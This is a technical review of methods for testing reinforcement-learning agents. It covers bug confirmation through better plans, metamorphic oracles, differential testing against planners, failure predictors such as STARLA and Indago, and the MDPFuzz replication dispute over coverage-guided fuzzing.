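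The drone experiment shows that a plain count of failures can be misleading. The drone has to reach a goal without hitting a building, and the safety threshold is a probability of 0.95. At the second-highest wind level, the policy was unsafe in only 15 states where it could have been safe. If the random runs were spread evenly over the states, at most about 30 would have started in those 15. Nearly all of the 613 failed tests must therefore have been crashes that no policy could reliably prevent, or bad luck in states that met the threshold. At the highest wind level, the policy was avoidably unsafe in 775 states, even though its designers had built it specifically to be safe.

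The time saved by ranking varies a lot. For the drone, ranking cut the running time by 85% at the lowest wind level and 40% at the highest. In the Barcelona task, an agent has to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps while obeying one-way streets, so the program ranks states by their effect on reward instead of safety. Ranking saved a third of the time on one policy and none on another, which turned out to be optimal everywhere.

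The largest test was Atari Skiing, with about 2.2 million combinations of position, ski angle and speed. Clusters of 25 states reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but the total time fell only from 127 minutes to 86 because computing the estimates took 40 minutes. Larger clusters saved less because they caused too many safe states to be marked as bad, and the program then ran extra tests around these enlarged regions. The agent avoided collisions unless it started too close to an obstacle.

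### Confirming a bug by finding a better plan

Many planning problems have far too many states to compute estimates for all of them. Researchers in AI planning, the field that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, have developed ways to check one state at a time. They call a state a bug if the policy does worse from it than some other policy would. Deciding exactly whether a state is a bug is as hard as solving the planning problem optimally, but any better plan is enough to confirm a bug, even if it isn't optimal.

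Suppose a policy reaches the goal from some state at a cost of 12, and a quick calculation shows that no plan can cost less than 8. This doesn't confirm a bug, because the best plan may still cost 12. If a planner finds a plan that costs 10, the state is a bug, and the policy's cost is at least 2 higher than necessary. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that, in general, optimistic bounds such as the 8 here add nothing to the search for bugs, even if the tester compares the bounds for two different states.

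They therefore tried several methods that need little computation to find a better plan. Aras, a program, tries to improve the policy's own plan. Lookahead tries every sequence of up to two actions and then lets the policy take over again. Neither was consistently better. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks, Lookahead found a better plan for 49% of the states that the policy solved, and Aras for 20%. In MatchingBlocksworld, a variant with dead ends, Lookahead did so for 8% and Aras for 60%.

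When the policy doesn't reach the goal at all, the tester needs to know whether the goal was reachable. If every action can be undone, as in Blocksworld, the goal is always reachable, so every such failure is a bug. Where dead ends exist, most failures may not be bugs. The goal was reachable from only about 1% of the states where the policy failed in MatchingBlocksworld, and from about 5% in Floortile, where robots paint a floor.

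Confirming a fault as Jain and colleagues define it takes more than this, because the tester has to prove that one state is safe and the next is unsafe. Proving a state safe is usually quick, because the search can stop once it finds a way to avoid danger, such as a loop that the agent can repeat forever. To prove a state unsafe, the search has to rule out every alternative.

The program works backwards along the failing run and stores its results for each state to avoid repeating work. It classified most states in a fraction of a second. On the same problems, value iteration, the standard way to compute estimates for all states at once, almost always ran out of its 12 gigabytes of memory. A search that starts from one failing run can therefore handle problems where evaluating every state would take too much memory.

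### Easier copies of the same problem

A tester may also be able to confirm a bug without a planner. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes π-fuzz, a 2022 framework that compares a policy's behaviour on pairs of states. One state in each pair is a relaxed copy of the other, so any solution to the original also solves the copy. The copy might be the same road with one parked car removed. If the agent drives safely past the car but crashes when it is gone, the crash was avoidable, because the actions that worked with the car there would also have worked without it.

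Testers call this a metamorphic oracle, and it works like the doubled-gravity check in *Gimitest*. Confirming a bug still requires a better plan, and the policy's own run on the harder problem provides one. However, the tester has to know what makes a problem easier, and the oracle can't detect a bug if the policy fails on both versions. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) shows how to build such oracles automatically for classical planning problems, where actions have no random effects.

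When the environment is random, a policy can do worse on the easier version by bad luck. Eniser and colleagues therefore run the policy N times on each version and report a bug only if it scores lower on the easier one every time. If the policy is equally good on both, this happens by chance with probability at most 1 in 2^N. With N = 10, 1,000 such pairs could still produce about one false alarm.

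### Retraining on the bugs

Eniser and colleagues then used the bugs to train agents. For each of six environments, they created a pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs of states and tested the policy on it at regular intervals during training. Some training episodes began from the bug states these tests found, and the rest from the usual starting states. The program used fewer bug states when the agent's rewards were fluctuating, because too much practice on bugs can make an agent forget the normal task.

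The comparison used policies that earned similar rewards, since a better policy would normally have fewer bugs anyway. The retrained agents had clearly fewer bugs in a moon-landing task and in highway driving, and slightly fewer in two grid tasks. Results were mixed at a road intersection and for a two-legged walking robot. Training also produced high-reward policies a little less often.

These gains are modest, and they may overstate the improvement because the extra starting states came from the same pool used to count bugs. The agents were therefore tested on some of the states they had trained on. Counting bugs on a fresh pool would show whether they had learned anything more general.

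### Is it the agent or the task?

Differential testing runs the same input through two independent systems and checks whether their results differ. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, compare an agent with a search-based planner. Their tool, AIProbe, generates 10,000 varied tasks, for example by moving obstacles and changing the start and the goal. If the agent fails a task that the planner solves, AIProbe reports an agent error. If the planner can't solve it either, AIProbe attributes the failure to the environment. The planner serves the same purpose as the second policy that Kang and colleagues used to filter crashes, but it can search for a solution to each task separately.

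The planner only needs a simulator that can run a sequence of actions and return the resulting state. It doesn't need the transition rule itself.

In a grid with lava, about 6,815 of the 10,000 tasks had no solution. The original agent failed all of these and none of the others, so the environment caused all its failures. When Mehta and colleagues removed information about lava from the agent's model, it failed about 2,138 solvable tasks. In a task where three agents must spread out to three landmarks without colliding, errors rose from 98 to 4,688 when the agents could no longer see one another's positions.

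In an aircraft-avoidance task, agents with deliberate defects made fewer than half as many errors as the original agent, apparently because they flew faster and so got away from the other aircraft. However, the paper's tables give anywhere from 54 to 483 failures for the original agent, so these figures are weak evidence.

AIProbe's evidence is stronger when it attributes a failure to the agent than to the environment, because a plan that works proves that the task has a solution, while a failed search may have missed one. In Flappy Bird, where a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, AIProbe's planner labelled 817 tasks unsolvable. Breadth-first search, which tries all shorter plans before longer ones, could establish this for only 20 tasks with the same limit of 30 minutes each. Both searches ran out of time on more than three quarters of the tasks. For the walking robot, AIProbe found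 about 7,880 failures but couldn't attribute any of them to the agent or the environment, because tiny variations in the physics simulator meant the same actions didn't always have the same result.

Blaming the agent for a failure may be too harsh even when the planner finds a safe sequence of actions. The planner can try something, fail and go back, while the agent gets one attempt and may not be able to see the hazard. With its limited information, the agent may have had no reason to choose the safe sequence.

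### Dangerous states along a successful run

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) uses search to find states that are dangerous but still survivable. The search program plays the game itself, trying one action after another. When it reaches an unsafe state, it backtracks to the last state with an untried action and continues from there until it completes the task. The completed path is called the reference run. Boundary states are the states on this run where the search took a failing path before it found the one that worked. They are close to failure, but the reference run shows a way to avoid it.

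If the environment is random, the program has to repeat each action often enough to see its rare outcomes. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, it needs

```
repetitions = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)
```

For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this gives 22 repetitions of every action in every state. The confidence applies to each outcome separately, so if there are 100 such outcomes in the states searched, the search will miss about ten of them on average.

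To test an agent, the program replays the reference run up to a boundary state and then hands control to the agent. Tappler and colleagues tested agents that play Super Mario Bros. this way, requiring each agent to survive for 40 steps and repeating each test ten times. An agent limited to running and jumping to the right failed 10% of the tests, and one with a larger set of moves failed about 38%. Starting tests a few steps before or after the boundary state revealed further failures. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took several days on a computing cluster.

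These percentages aren't failure rates in normal play, because the tester puts Mario in dangerous situations that the agent might rarely reach by itself. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also argues that the method depends on finding a reference run that solves the task and passes near every kind of danger, so it may miss problems elsewhere in a complex environment. A single reference run suits the Mario levels, where progress is nearly always to the right, but it would cover only one of the thousands of reasonable routes a driver could take through a city.

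In a follow-up, *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) also used the search to repair agents. They made many variations of the reference run, kept successful ones that passed near the states where the agent had failed, and retrained the agent on them. For comparison, they gave other copies of the agent additional ordinary training, with the same total number of episodes.

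Unlike ordinary training, repair made the agents safer, though not always at the first attempt. On Mario's third level, one round of repair brought the failure rate close to zero but left the agent with a low score, because it now got stuck at a place the tests didn't cover. A second round fixed this. On the fourth level, the first round fixed most of the original failures but caused so many new ones that the agent became less safe overall. After the second round, only one test still failed, in three of five repetitions of the experiment. In a grid with lava, repair reduced failures to 0.62% of tests. The paper's text gives the original rate as 16%, but its chart only goes up to 3%, so the true figure was probably 1.6%.

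### The price of certainty

An explicit model lets a tester judge states that the agent has never visited, which successful runs alone cannot do. However, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each of CartPole's four variables into 20 bands gives 160,000 states, which is manageable. The two-legged walker has 24 variables, and the same division gives about 10^31 states. Using bands also weakens any proof based on the model, because the model treats all situations in the same bands as identical, even though they can lead to different outcomes.

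A tester who only wants to find avoidable failures can often use a substitute policy or a planner instead of a complete model of the environment. A complete model is much more useful for showing that a failure was unavoidable, or that the agent has no mistakes left, because both require ruling out every alternative.

Pranger and colleagues hope to have the program learn the model while the agent trains. This would save a lot of manual work, but the proof would depend on how accurate the learned transitions are. The transitions are likely to be least accurate near rare failures, because a well-trained agent seldom reaches those states.

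## Learning to predict failures from earlier runs

A tester without a model of the environment can still learn from the agent's past test runs which inputs are risky. The obvious method, training a classifier on those runs to sort new inputs into likely failures and likely passes, is impractical for a good agent. The classifier needs at least dozens of failures to learn from, random testing takes far too long to find that many, and a tester who already had them would have little need for the classifier.

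Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, addressed this problem by training a failure predictor on episodes from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. Those versions fail often, and the records already exist from training. They then used the predictor to choose tests for the finished agent.

### Borrowing failures from weaker agents

The predictor is a function f that takes the starting conditions x of an episode and returns an estimated probability of failure, f(x). A search with it works like this:

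1. Draw a large batch of starting conditions at random.
2. Compute f(x) for each one, which is far quicker than simulating an episode.
3. Run the finished agent from the start with the highest value.
4. If the agent passes, draw a new batch and try again.

A bad predictor wastes tests, but it can't cause a false alarm, because the tester reports a failure only when the finished agent has actually failed.

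The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail from related states. Suppose a half-trained CartPole agent fails from 10% of starts, mostly those where the cart is moving fast towards the nearer end of the track. Suppose the finished agent fails only from the most extreme of these. Testing the finished agent only from starts where the half-trained agent fails would then find failures ten times faster than random testing. A predictor that also correctly ranks those starts by risk can find failures much faster still.

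The assumption can be wrong. A car that has learned to drive fast may leave the road at bends that an earlier, slower and less skilled version took safely, so the earlier version's crash records wouldn't include those bends. Earlier versions also aren't always weaker. Uesato and colleagues found that robustness did not rise steadily over training.

They also used the predictor to estimate how often the agent fails. The tester runs more tests from risky starts, then gives failures from those starts less weight to correct for the extra testing. Suppose the predictor flags 1% of all starts, and the tester runs half of 10,000 tests from flagged starts. A failure from a flagged start then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, and a failure from any other start counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 40 tests from flagged starts fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.02 / 10,000, or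 8 in 100,000.

This estimate is unbiased even with a poor predictor, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions. A single repetition can still be badly wrong. One failure among the unflagged starts would have raised the estimate from 8 to about 28 in 100,000. If the predictor has overlooked a small failure region, most repetitions will include no failures from that region and will give too low a rate. A poor predictor is therefore more dangerous when the goal is to estimate a rate than when it is to find failures, where it only slows the search.

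Uesato and colleagues tried both uses on a simulated car and humanoid robot. Random testing could miss the failures entirely, sometimes even with as much computing as training. With the predictor, they found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster, in minutes to hours instead of days. Gains that large are possible only when failures are very rare. If an agent fails in 1% of random tests, even a perfect predictor can't be more than 100 times faster than random testing.

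### Joining episodes together

STARLA, the method in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, makes its predictions from whole episodes instead of starting conditions. It was built for agents that estimate, for each action available in a state, how much reward they can expect from then on. These estimates are called Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. STARLA puts two states in the same group if their Q-values fall into the same buckets of width d:

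```
s1 and s2 share a group if, for every action a:

    ⌈Q(s1, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s2, a) / d⌉        (⌈ ⌉ = round up)
```

With d = 1, a state with Q-values of 41.3 for "left" and 43.8 for "right" is grouped with one whose values are 41.9 and 43.2, since both pairs round up to 42 and 44. The rationale is that the agent evaluates the two states alike. But if the agent mistakes a dangerous state for a safe one, that state is grouped with states that really are safe.

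A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then learns to classify episodes as faulty or not from the groups they visited, ignoring the order. In CartPole the training data were 2,111 episodes, most of them random runs of the finished agent and the rest from its training. The forest was right 97% of the time with 1,035 groups (d = 1), 77% with only four groups, and 63% with 195,073 groups (d = 0.005), which is slightly worse than calling every episode fault-free.

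The 97% is less impressive than it sounds because the forest's input records every group visited during the episode, including those visited in the last few states before the cart leaves the track. The forest may therefore often be recognising a failure rather than predicting one.

STARLA then searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best episodes found so far. It cuts an episode at a random state, looks for another episode that visited a state in the same group, and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. It occasionally changes a state slightly and runs the agent from there. It favours episodes with low reward, a high predicted chance of a fault, or actions that the agent only narrowly preferred to the alternatives.

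The agent has never played a joined episode, so the program has to replay it at the end. If the agent departs from the episode, the program shows it the episode's state in place of the real one, and discards the episode if the agent still chooses a different action. The paper defends this substitution as a kind of sensor noise and reports that 94% of the swapped CartPole states had a cosine distance below 0.25. But a cosine distance of 0.25 is an angle of about 41 degrees, and the measure ignores size, so doubling all four of CartPole's state variables gives a distance of zero. Some of STARLA's failures may therefore require larger errors than a real sensor would produce.

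In CartPole, a fault meant that the cart ran off the track, while a fallen pole counted as normal. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, it meant going over the wrong hill. STARLA and random testing had the same number of episodes to run:

| Task | Episodes run | Faulty episodes, STARLA | Faulty episodes, random testing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
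| CartPole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | +32% |
| CartPole, counting initial runs | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | +25% |
| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | +19% |
| Mountain Car, counting initial runs | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | +11% |

The rows that count initial runs include the 1,500 random episodes STARLA needs before it can start, so they are the fairer comparison for someone testing an agent from scratch. The differences are statistically significant but small. These agents hardly needed a search, because the CartPole agent failed in a third of random episodes and the Mountain Car agent in 13%. The table also counts episodes rather than distinct faults, and joined episodes can share long stretches.

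The search took 89 minutes in CartPole. At the speed Lin and colleagues report for their version of the task, random testing would run more than 100,000 episodes in that time, although their machine was probably faster. The STARLA paper acknowledges that random testing may do better when simulation takes little compute.

STARLA also produces readable rules by training a single decision tree to separate faulty episodes from sound ones. The rules had a median precision of about 99% in CartPole and 96% in Mountain Car. Under one CartPole rule, an episode is faulty if it visits groups 12 and 23 and never visits group 5. In groups 12 and 23, the cart is close to the right-hand end of the track and the pole leans strongly to the right, so the agent has to push right and run off the track. In group 5, the pole is nearly upright and some track remains.

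The rule is correct and easy to understand, but like a ranking based on visits, it identifies when the cart is already bound to fail, not the earlier mistake. The training data is also flawed. The faulty episodes came from STARLA's search and the sound ones from random runs, so the tree could score well partly by telling the two sources apart.

### Searching with a surrogate

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) went back to predicting failures from the starting conditions. Their tool, Indago, trains a small neural network on the agent's training logs. They call the network a surrogate because it stands in for running the agent. They drop the earliest episodes from the logs because an agent that is still acting almost at random fails everywhere.

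Indago raises an input's predicted risk step by step, whereas Uesato and colleagues pick the riskiest of many random inputs. It calculates how much the predicted risk would change with each number in the input, changes the most influential one, and repeats. It can do this by hill climbing, which keeps improving one input, or with a genetic algorithm, which works on a population of inputs. The search can start from random inputs or from inputs that made the agent fail during training, and Indago runs only the final input in the simulator.

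The three tasks were parking a car, keeping a humanoid robot on its feet, and driving along a track whose shape the tester chooses. All three agents had reached a 100% success rate over their last 100 training episodes. Each method chose 100 tests, and Biagiola and Tonella repeated everything ten times. In the two tasks with unpredictable simulators, an input counted as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of ten runs. The average numbers of failures were:

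| How the tests were chosen | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Riskiest of many random inputs | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from random inputs | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Genetic algorithm from random inputs | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from old failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm from old failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The second row shows the method of Uesato and colleagues. It did much better than random testing in two tasks, which is independent evidence that weak and strong agents fail in related situations.

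Indago's best results are even better, but only when its search starts from earlier failures. When the search started from random inputs, it found no more failures overall than the simpler method of picking the riskiest of many random inputs. Most of Indago's advantage in Parking and Driving therefore came from using the agent's earlier failures as starting points.

The surrogates were poor classifiers. In Parking, only 24% of the inputs that the network flagged were failures, and it caught only 17% of all failures. In Driving, the figures were 25% and 12%. A predictor whose flags are wrong three times out of four is still very useful to a search when random tests fail 1% of the time. The humanoid surrogate was the most accurate, at 62% and 48%, yet the searches found the fewest failures there. Biagiola and Tonella measured accuracy on training logs, so a good score may only mean that the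 network can predict where a partly trained robot falls.

They also resumed training on the failures, and the agents learned to handle all of them, so these failures were avoidable.

### New failures or old ones?

A predictor trained on old failures might find only similar ones. To check this, Biagiola and Tonella clustered similar failures and used entropy to measure how evenly each method's failures were spread across the clusters. Entropy is 0% if all the failures are in one cluster and 100% if every cluster has the same number. They did this separately for the starting conditions and for what the agent then did.

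The genetic algorithm found 42 failures in Driving, with an entropy of 98% for the tracks but only 13% for the car's behaviour. This means the car went wrong in much the same way on many different roads. Hill climbing found only 11 failures, but their entropy for behaviour was 87%, so someone who wants to know how many different things are wrong with the agent would learn more from them.

The strongest evidence that Indago finds old failures comes from replaying the agent's training failures. In Parking, rerunning the finished agent on the inputs from those failures produced 31 failures, more than either version of Indago, without a surrogate. In Driving, replay found 13, about as many as hill climbing. The replayed failures also fell into nearly every cluster in these two tasks, so Indago added hardly any new kinds of failure. However, the clusters can be very coarse. The main Parking experiment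 had only two clusters of starting conditions.

Biagiola and Tonella conclude that replay and Indago complement each other, because individual clusters tend to contain mostly failures from one method or the other. They measure this with a purity score, which is the chance that two random draws from a cluster come from the same method. For the starting conditions in Parking, the purity for replay and hill climbing was 60%. But replay found 31 failures and hill climbing 13, so the purity would be 58% even if both methods' failures were spread over the clusters in the same proportions. In Driving the corresponding figures are 54% and 50%, so in both cases the two methods complement each other very little. The genetic algorithm's failures in Parking were more clearly separate, with a purity of 82% against an expected 50%.

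The results on the humanoid robot are better evidence that the predictor helps. Replay found one failure and reached about a third of the clusters, while Indago found three or four failures and reached nearly all the clusters.

Biagiola and Tonella then made the test harder by training new agents on simplified versions of the tasks, so that the finished agents handled most of the inputs they had failed on during training. Replay found only one or two failures per 100 tests, and hill climbing from random inputs found three in each task. Hill climbing did better when the surrogate also learned from near misses, measured for example by how low the robot's body had sunk or how far the car had strayed from the middle of the road. It then found 12 failures in Humanoid and 10 in Driving, but still only three in Parking, where the measure was the length of the episode, which may just reflect how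 far the car started from its space.

A predictor can find failures that the agent never had in training, at least if the tester can measure how close each successful episode came to failing. But the old and new failures come from the same few numbers that describe how an episode starts, so none of these experiments shows that a predictor can find a failure whose cause never came up in training.

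### Predictors since 2025

In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) tried to make Indago search a wider range of inputs. Their version, INDAGO-Nexus, uses the same kind of surrogate but also favours inputs unlike those it has already selected. They compared it with Indago's genetic algorithm over 50 repetitions, counting each cluster of behaviour as a distinct failure.

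In Parking, the original Indago found a median of 14.5 failures, compared with 10 for INDAGO-Nexus. But the median entropy of Indago's inputs was 0%, so in at least half the repetitions every failure came from a single cluster of inputs. INDAGO-Nexus had an entropy of 64% and found seven distinct failures to Indago's five. In Driving, INDAGO-Nexus found 5.5 distinct failures and Indago found three, while in Humanoid both found one.

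It is less clear that the preference for diversity explains the gain in Driving. Some versions of INDAGO-Nexus finished each search by running the candidate with the highest predicted risk, while others ran the one that best balanced risk and diversity. In Driving, the versions that ran the highest-risk candidate found six distinct failures, and those that balanced risk and diversity found about five.

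Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-Nexus reached its first failure 18% to 67% sooner than the original tool. But the original tool's times barely varied between repetitions, which suggests they mostly reflect a fixed search time. Some of the Driving runs also took place on a different machine, where they were considerably faster. The speed results are therefore less convincing than those on distinct failures.

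*Surrogate Reloaded* (Van den Wildenberg, 2025) replaced Indago's network with an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes sequences, so that the surrogate could use the first steps of an episode as well as the starting conditions. The agent's behaviour in the failures found was not significantly more varied. Eleven of the 15 best models used only the first two steps, and longer sequences made the predictions less accurate.

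Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents that failed in fewer than 0.5% of random tests, a harder setting than Indago's. One of the methods they compared, G-Model, trains a generative model to propose test inputs. In all four environments, it needed more tests than random testing to find a first failure, for example 658 against 492 in CartPole and 4,008 against 1,261 for a humanoid robot. G-Model doesn't learn from the agent's earlier runs, so this result is little evidence about Indago. Their own method is a more relevant comparison for Indago. It has no trained model. The tester specifies which starts look hardest, such as a cart far from the centre and moving fast, and the method spreads its tests out, beginning with those starts. It needed 63 tests to find a first failure in CartPole and 525 for the humanoid. Indago's experiments include no such baseline, so they don't show whether its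 surrogates learned anything that a tester couldn't have specified in advance.

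## Fuzzing agents with coverage, curiosity and diversity as guides

A tester with no earlier failures to learn from can still search by fuzzing, a form of trial and error that starts from a pool of test inputs called seeds. The fuzzer alters a seed slightly, runs the system on the result, and adds the altered input to the pool if it meets some criterion. For ordinary programs, the criterion is usually code coverage. If an input makes the program run a line that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further, since untested code may contain bugs. An agent's network has no such lines, so fuzzing an agent requires a different criterion.

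### The MDPFuzz loop

Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, used two reasons: the agent earned less than before, or it went through an unfamiliar sequence of states. Their tool sees only the states of each episode and its return, so it doesn't need access to the network or the environment's transition rule. It first spends two hours running the agent from random starts to fill the pool. For the next 12 hours it repeats these steps:

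1. Pick a seed, favouring seeds with high sensitivity.
2. Make a small random change to it.
3. Run the agent from the altered start.
4. If the agent crashes, record the start as a failure.
5. If it doesn't crash, add the start to the pool if the return is lower than the original seed's or the sequence of states is unfamiliar.

"Crash" here means any serious failure, such as a collision or a fall. MDPFuzz alters only the initial state of an episode, because changing a later one could produce an impossible situation, such as a car appearing from nowhere.

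Sensitivity measures how much the return changes when the start changes a little:

```
sensitivity(x) = |return from x − return from (x + δ)| / size of δ

chance of picking x = sensitivity(x) / sum of all seeds' sensitivities
```

Suppose a shift of 0.1 lowers the return from 200 to 198 for one seed and from 200 to 120 for another. Dividing the drop by the shift gives sensitivities of 20 and 800, so MDPFuzz picks the second seed 40 times as often. Such an abrupt change suggests that the edge of a failure region may be nearby. Measuring sensitivity takes an extra run per seed, though, and a single random shift can miss the edge by pointing away from it.

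### Turning "unfamiliar" into a number

Measuring a run's distance from every earlier run can show whether it is new, but this takes longer as runs accumulate. For driving episodes of 100 steps, Pang and colleagues found that comparing one run with 1,000 earlier ones took 54 seconds, and comparing it with 3,000 took 157 seconds. Their alternative takes a quarter of a second regardless of the number of earlier runs.

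It uses a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a weighted sum of bell curves, each with its own centre and spread. The height of this sum at a state is called the density, and it is high where earlier runs often went and low where they rarely did. For example, with a single bell curve over pole angles, centred on upright (0 degrees) with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the density is 0.40 at 0 degrees and 0.004 at 3 degrees.

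For a fixed policy in a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current one. The density of a whole run is therefore the density of its first state multiplied by one factor for each step:

```
density(run) = p(s0) × p(s0, s1)/p(s0) × p(s1, s2)/p(s1) × ...
```

One mixture model gives p for single states, and a second gives it for pairs of consecutive states. MDPFuzz treats a run as unfamiliar if its density is below 0.01, and then updates both models so that similar runs will have higher densities. In an example from the paper, MDPFuzz adds a run with a density of 0.008 to the pool. The update raises the run's density to 0.048, so MDPFuzz would then keep a similar run only if it lowered the return.

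### What MDPFuzz found

Pang and colleagues tested five systems: two self-driving programs in the CARLA simulator, a set of networks that steer aircraft away from collisions (ACAS Xu), a team of agents that must reach landmarks without bumping into each other, and a two-legged walking robot. The counts are averages of three 12-hour searches.

| System | Altered starts tried | Crashes found | Crashes per 1,000 starts |
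|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 | 47 |
| Driving, imitation of an expert | 3,167 | 88 | 28 |
| Aircraft avoidance | 161,543 | 136 | 0.8 |
| Cooperating agents | 531,200 | 81 | 0.2 |
| Walking robot | 6,602 | 124 | 19 |

The MDPFuzz experiments used only starts from which a good policy could avoid crashing. The self-driving car, for example, always starts at rest and could stay put. But the experiments count crashing starts, many of which may come from the same fault. A sensitive seed stays in the pool after one of its altered copies crashes, so MDPFuzz can return to it and find nearly the same crash again.

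The experiments also had no random-testing baseline. Kang and colleagues later measured a failure rate of 1.6% in random tests of a walking agent trained with the same algorithm, not much below the 1.9% in the table. The agents may have differed, since Pang and colleagues report that their random seeds caused almost no crashes.

MDPFuzz found more crashes in every system tested with its test for unfamiliar runs than without it. In the aircraft task, the version without the test found almost nothing new after four hours and ran out of seeds, while the full version found another 37 crashes in the remaining eight hours. This looked like good evidence that coverage helps to find failures in agents.

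### What remained without coverage

The result didn't hold up when Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) tried to replicate it in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*. They first ran the original code and found serious bugs in it. In the cooperative task, running the agents overwrote each stored seed with the final state of the episode, so the tool was altering situations in which the agents had already crashed or finished. In the walking task, about 20% of the alterations changed nothing.

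The code included a coverage-free version for only one of the tasks, and that version calculated the coverage values and then ignored them. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison did the same for every task. If so, the coverage-free version spent much of its 12 hours on calculations it didn't need.

They fixed the bugs, wrote proper coverage-free versions, and repeated the 12-hour searches, allowing twice as long for driving. The coverage-free version, which they call Fuzzer, now found more crashes than MDPFuzz in all four tasks except driving. Outside driving, Fuzzer ran as many tests as MDPFuzz in less than half the time, but speed doesn't fully explain its lead, because it was also ahead after the same number of tests.

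Next, they rewrote both versions from the published description and added three tasks: CartPole, LunarLander and a taxi that picks up passengers on a grid. Each method ran the same number of tests, 5,000, so Fuzzer no longer benefited from being faster. They repeated each search five times, or three times for driving. Fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in all seven tasks, including 33% more in driving and 175% more in aircraft avoidance, though its results there varied a lot between repetitions. Calculating coverage more than doubled the running time in every task except driving, where the simulator is so slow that the extra work adds little to the total.

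Poor settings might have explained this, so Mazouni and Gotlieb tried 20 combinations of the number of bell curves and how fast the models update. None made coverage worthwhile. Changing the 0.01 threshold to 0.1 or 1 also made little difference, because most densities were close to either zero or infinity.

The formula makes such extreme values likely. A density, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1. Over 99 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step multiplies the density by about 0.00003, while a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by over 12,000. Measuring a pole's angle in degrees instead of radians divides the density of a 100-state run by about 10^176, which would make practically every run look unfamiliar. The original code avoided huge values by capping each step's factor at 1, but then the density can only fall as an episode gets longer, so long episodes tend to look new.

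Without coverage, the fuzzer keeps an altered start only if the agent earned less from it than from the original seed. This simple search for low returns was enough to beat random testing in all seven tasks except LunarLander. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the LunarLander agent from four million evenly spaced starts and found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions, which should have suited a fuzzer. They don't explain why it did no better than random testing. Perhaps the return doesn't fall much as the starts get closer to a failure region.

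They recommend Fuzzer over MDPFuzz, and the later MDPFuzz-based tools they reviewed had also dropped its mixture models. Kang and colleagues used the corrected release to compare fuzzers. Since that release contains both versions, a good score for "MDPFuzz" in recent work isn't necessarily evidence that coverage helps.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

A similar dispute had already arisen about networks that classify images. DeepXplore, a testing tool published by Pei and colleagues in 2017, introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. If a set of images together activates 600 of 1,000 neurons, coverage is 60%. DeepXplore altered images both to activate new neurons and to make several networks classify the same image differently, which means at least one of them must be wrong.

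*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that tools of this kind find errors because they search for them, and that coverage contributes little. Inputs that fool a network exist almost everywhere, whichever neurons are active, so a search will find them regardless of coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage produced tests that found fewer errors, looked less natural, and pushed the network's answers towards certain classes.

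Yuan, Pang and Wang, who also built MDPFuzz, responded in 2023 with a new criterion. They argued that earlier criteria wrongly counted neurons one at a time, and theirs instead describes how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. They reported that it tracks the diversity of a test set and helps to find errors. This is a reasonable defence of coverage in general, although the three researchers accept the criticism of the original measure.

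In the MDPFuzz replication, as in the 2019 argument, the search for bad outcomes seems to have produced the results that the designers credited to coverage.

Pang and colleagues decided against neuron coverage for agents. It requires access to the network, which a tester of a commercial product may not have. It also rates each input separately, while an agent's failure develops over a series of inputs. And because a 300-step episode runs the network 300 times, a few ordinary episodes may activate nearly every neuron that will ever be active, after which the measure no longer distinguishes between tests.

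Neuron activity can still help to recognise danger. In all five systems, its patterns differed clearly between crashing and normal episodes, and a detector trained on these patterns could tell the two apart with an AUC above 0.78. Pang and colleagues conclude that their tool reaches unusual parts of the network's internal logic. But a car about to hit a fence also receives unusual input, so the difference in neuron activity may only reflect that input.

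### A covered state is not a tested decision

Coverage for a policy can also mean the share of state regions visited. This measure is closer to what a tester cares about, and it doesn't require access to the network. But testers usually don't know how many regions are reachable, so 30% coverage could mean that most of the reachable regions are still unvisited or that almost none are.

MDPFuzz counts sequences of states, so it can distinguish a car that reaches a junction after braking from one that reaches it after swerving. But the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so there is no useful total to measure coverage against, and MDPFuzz can only compare how unusual runs are.

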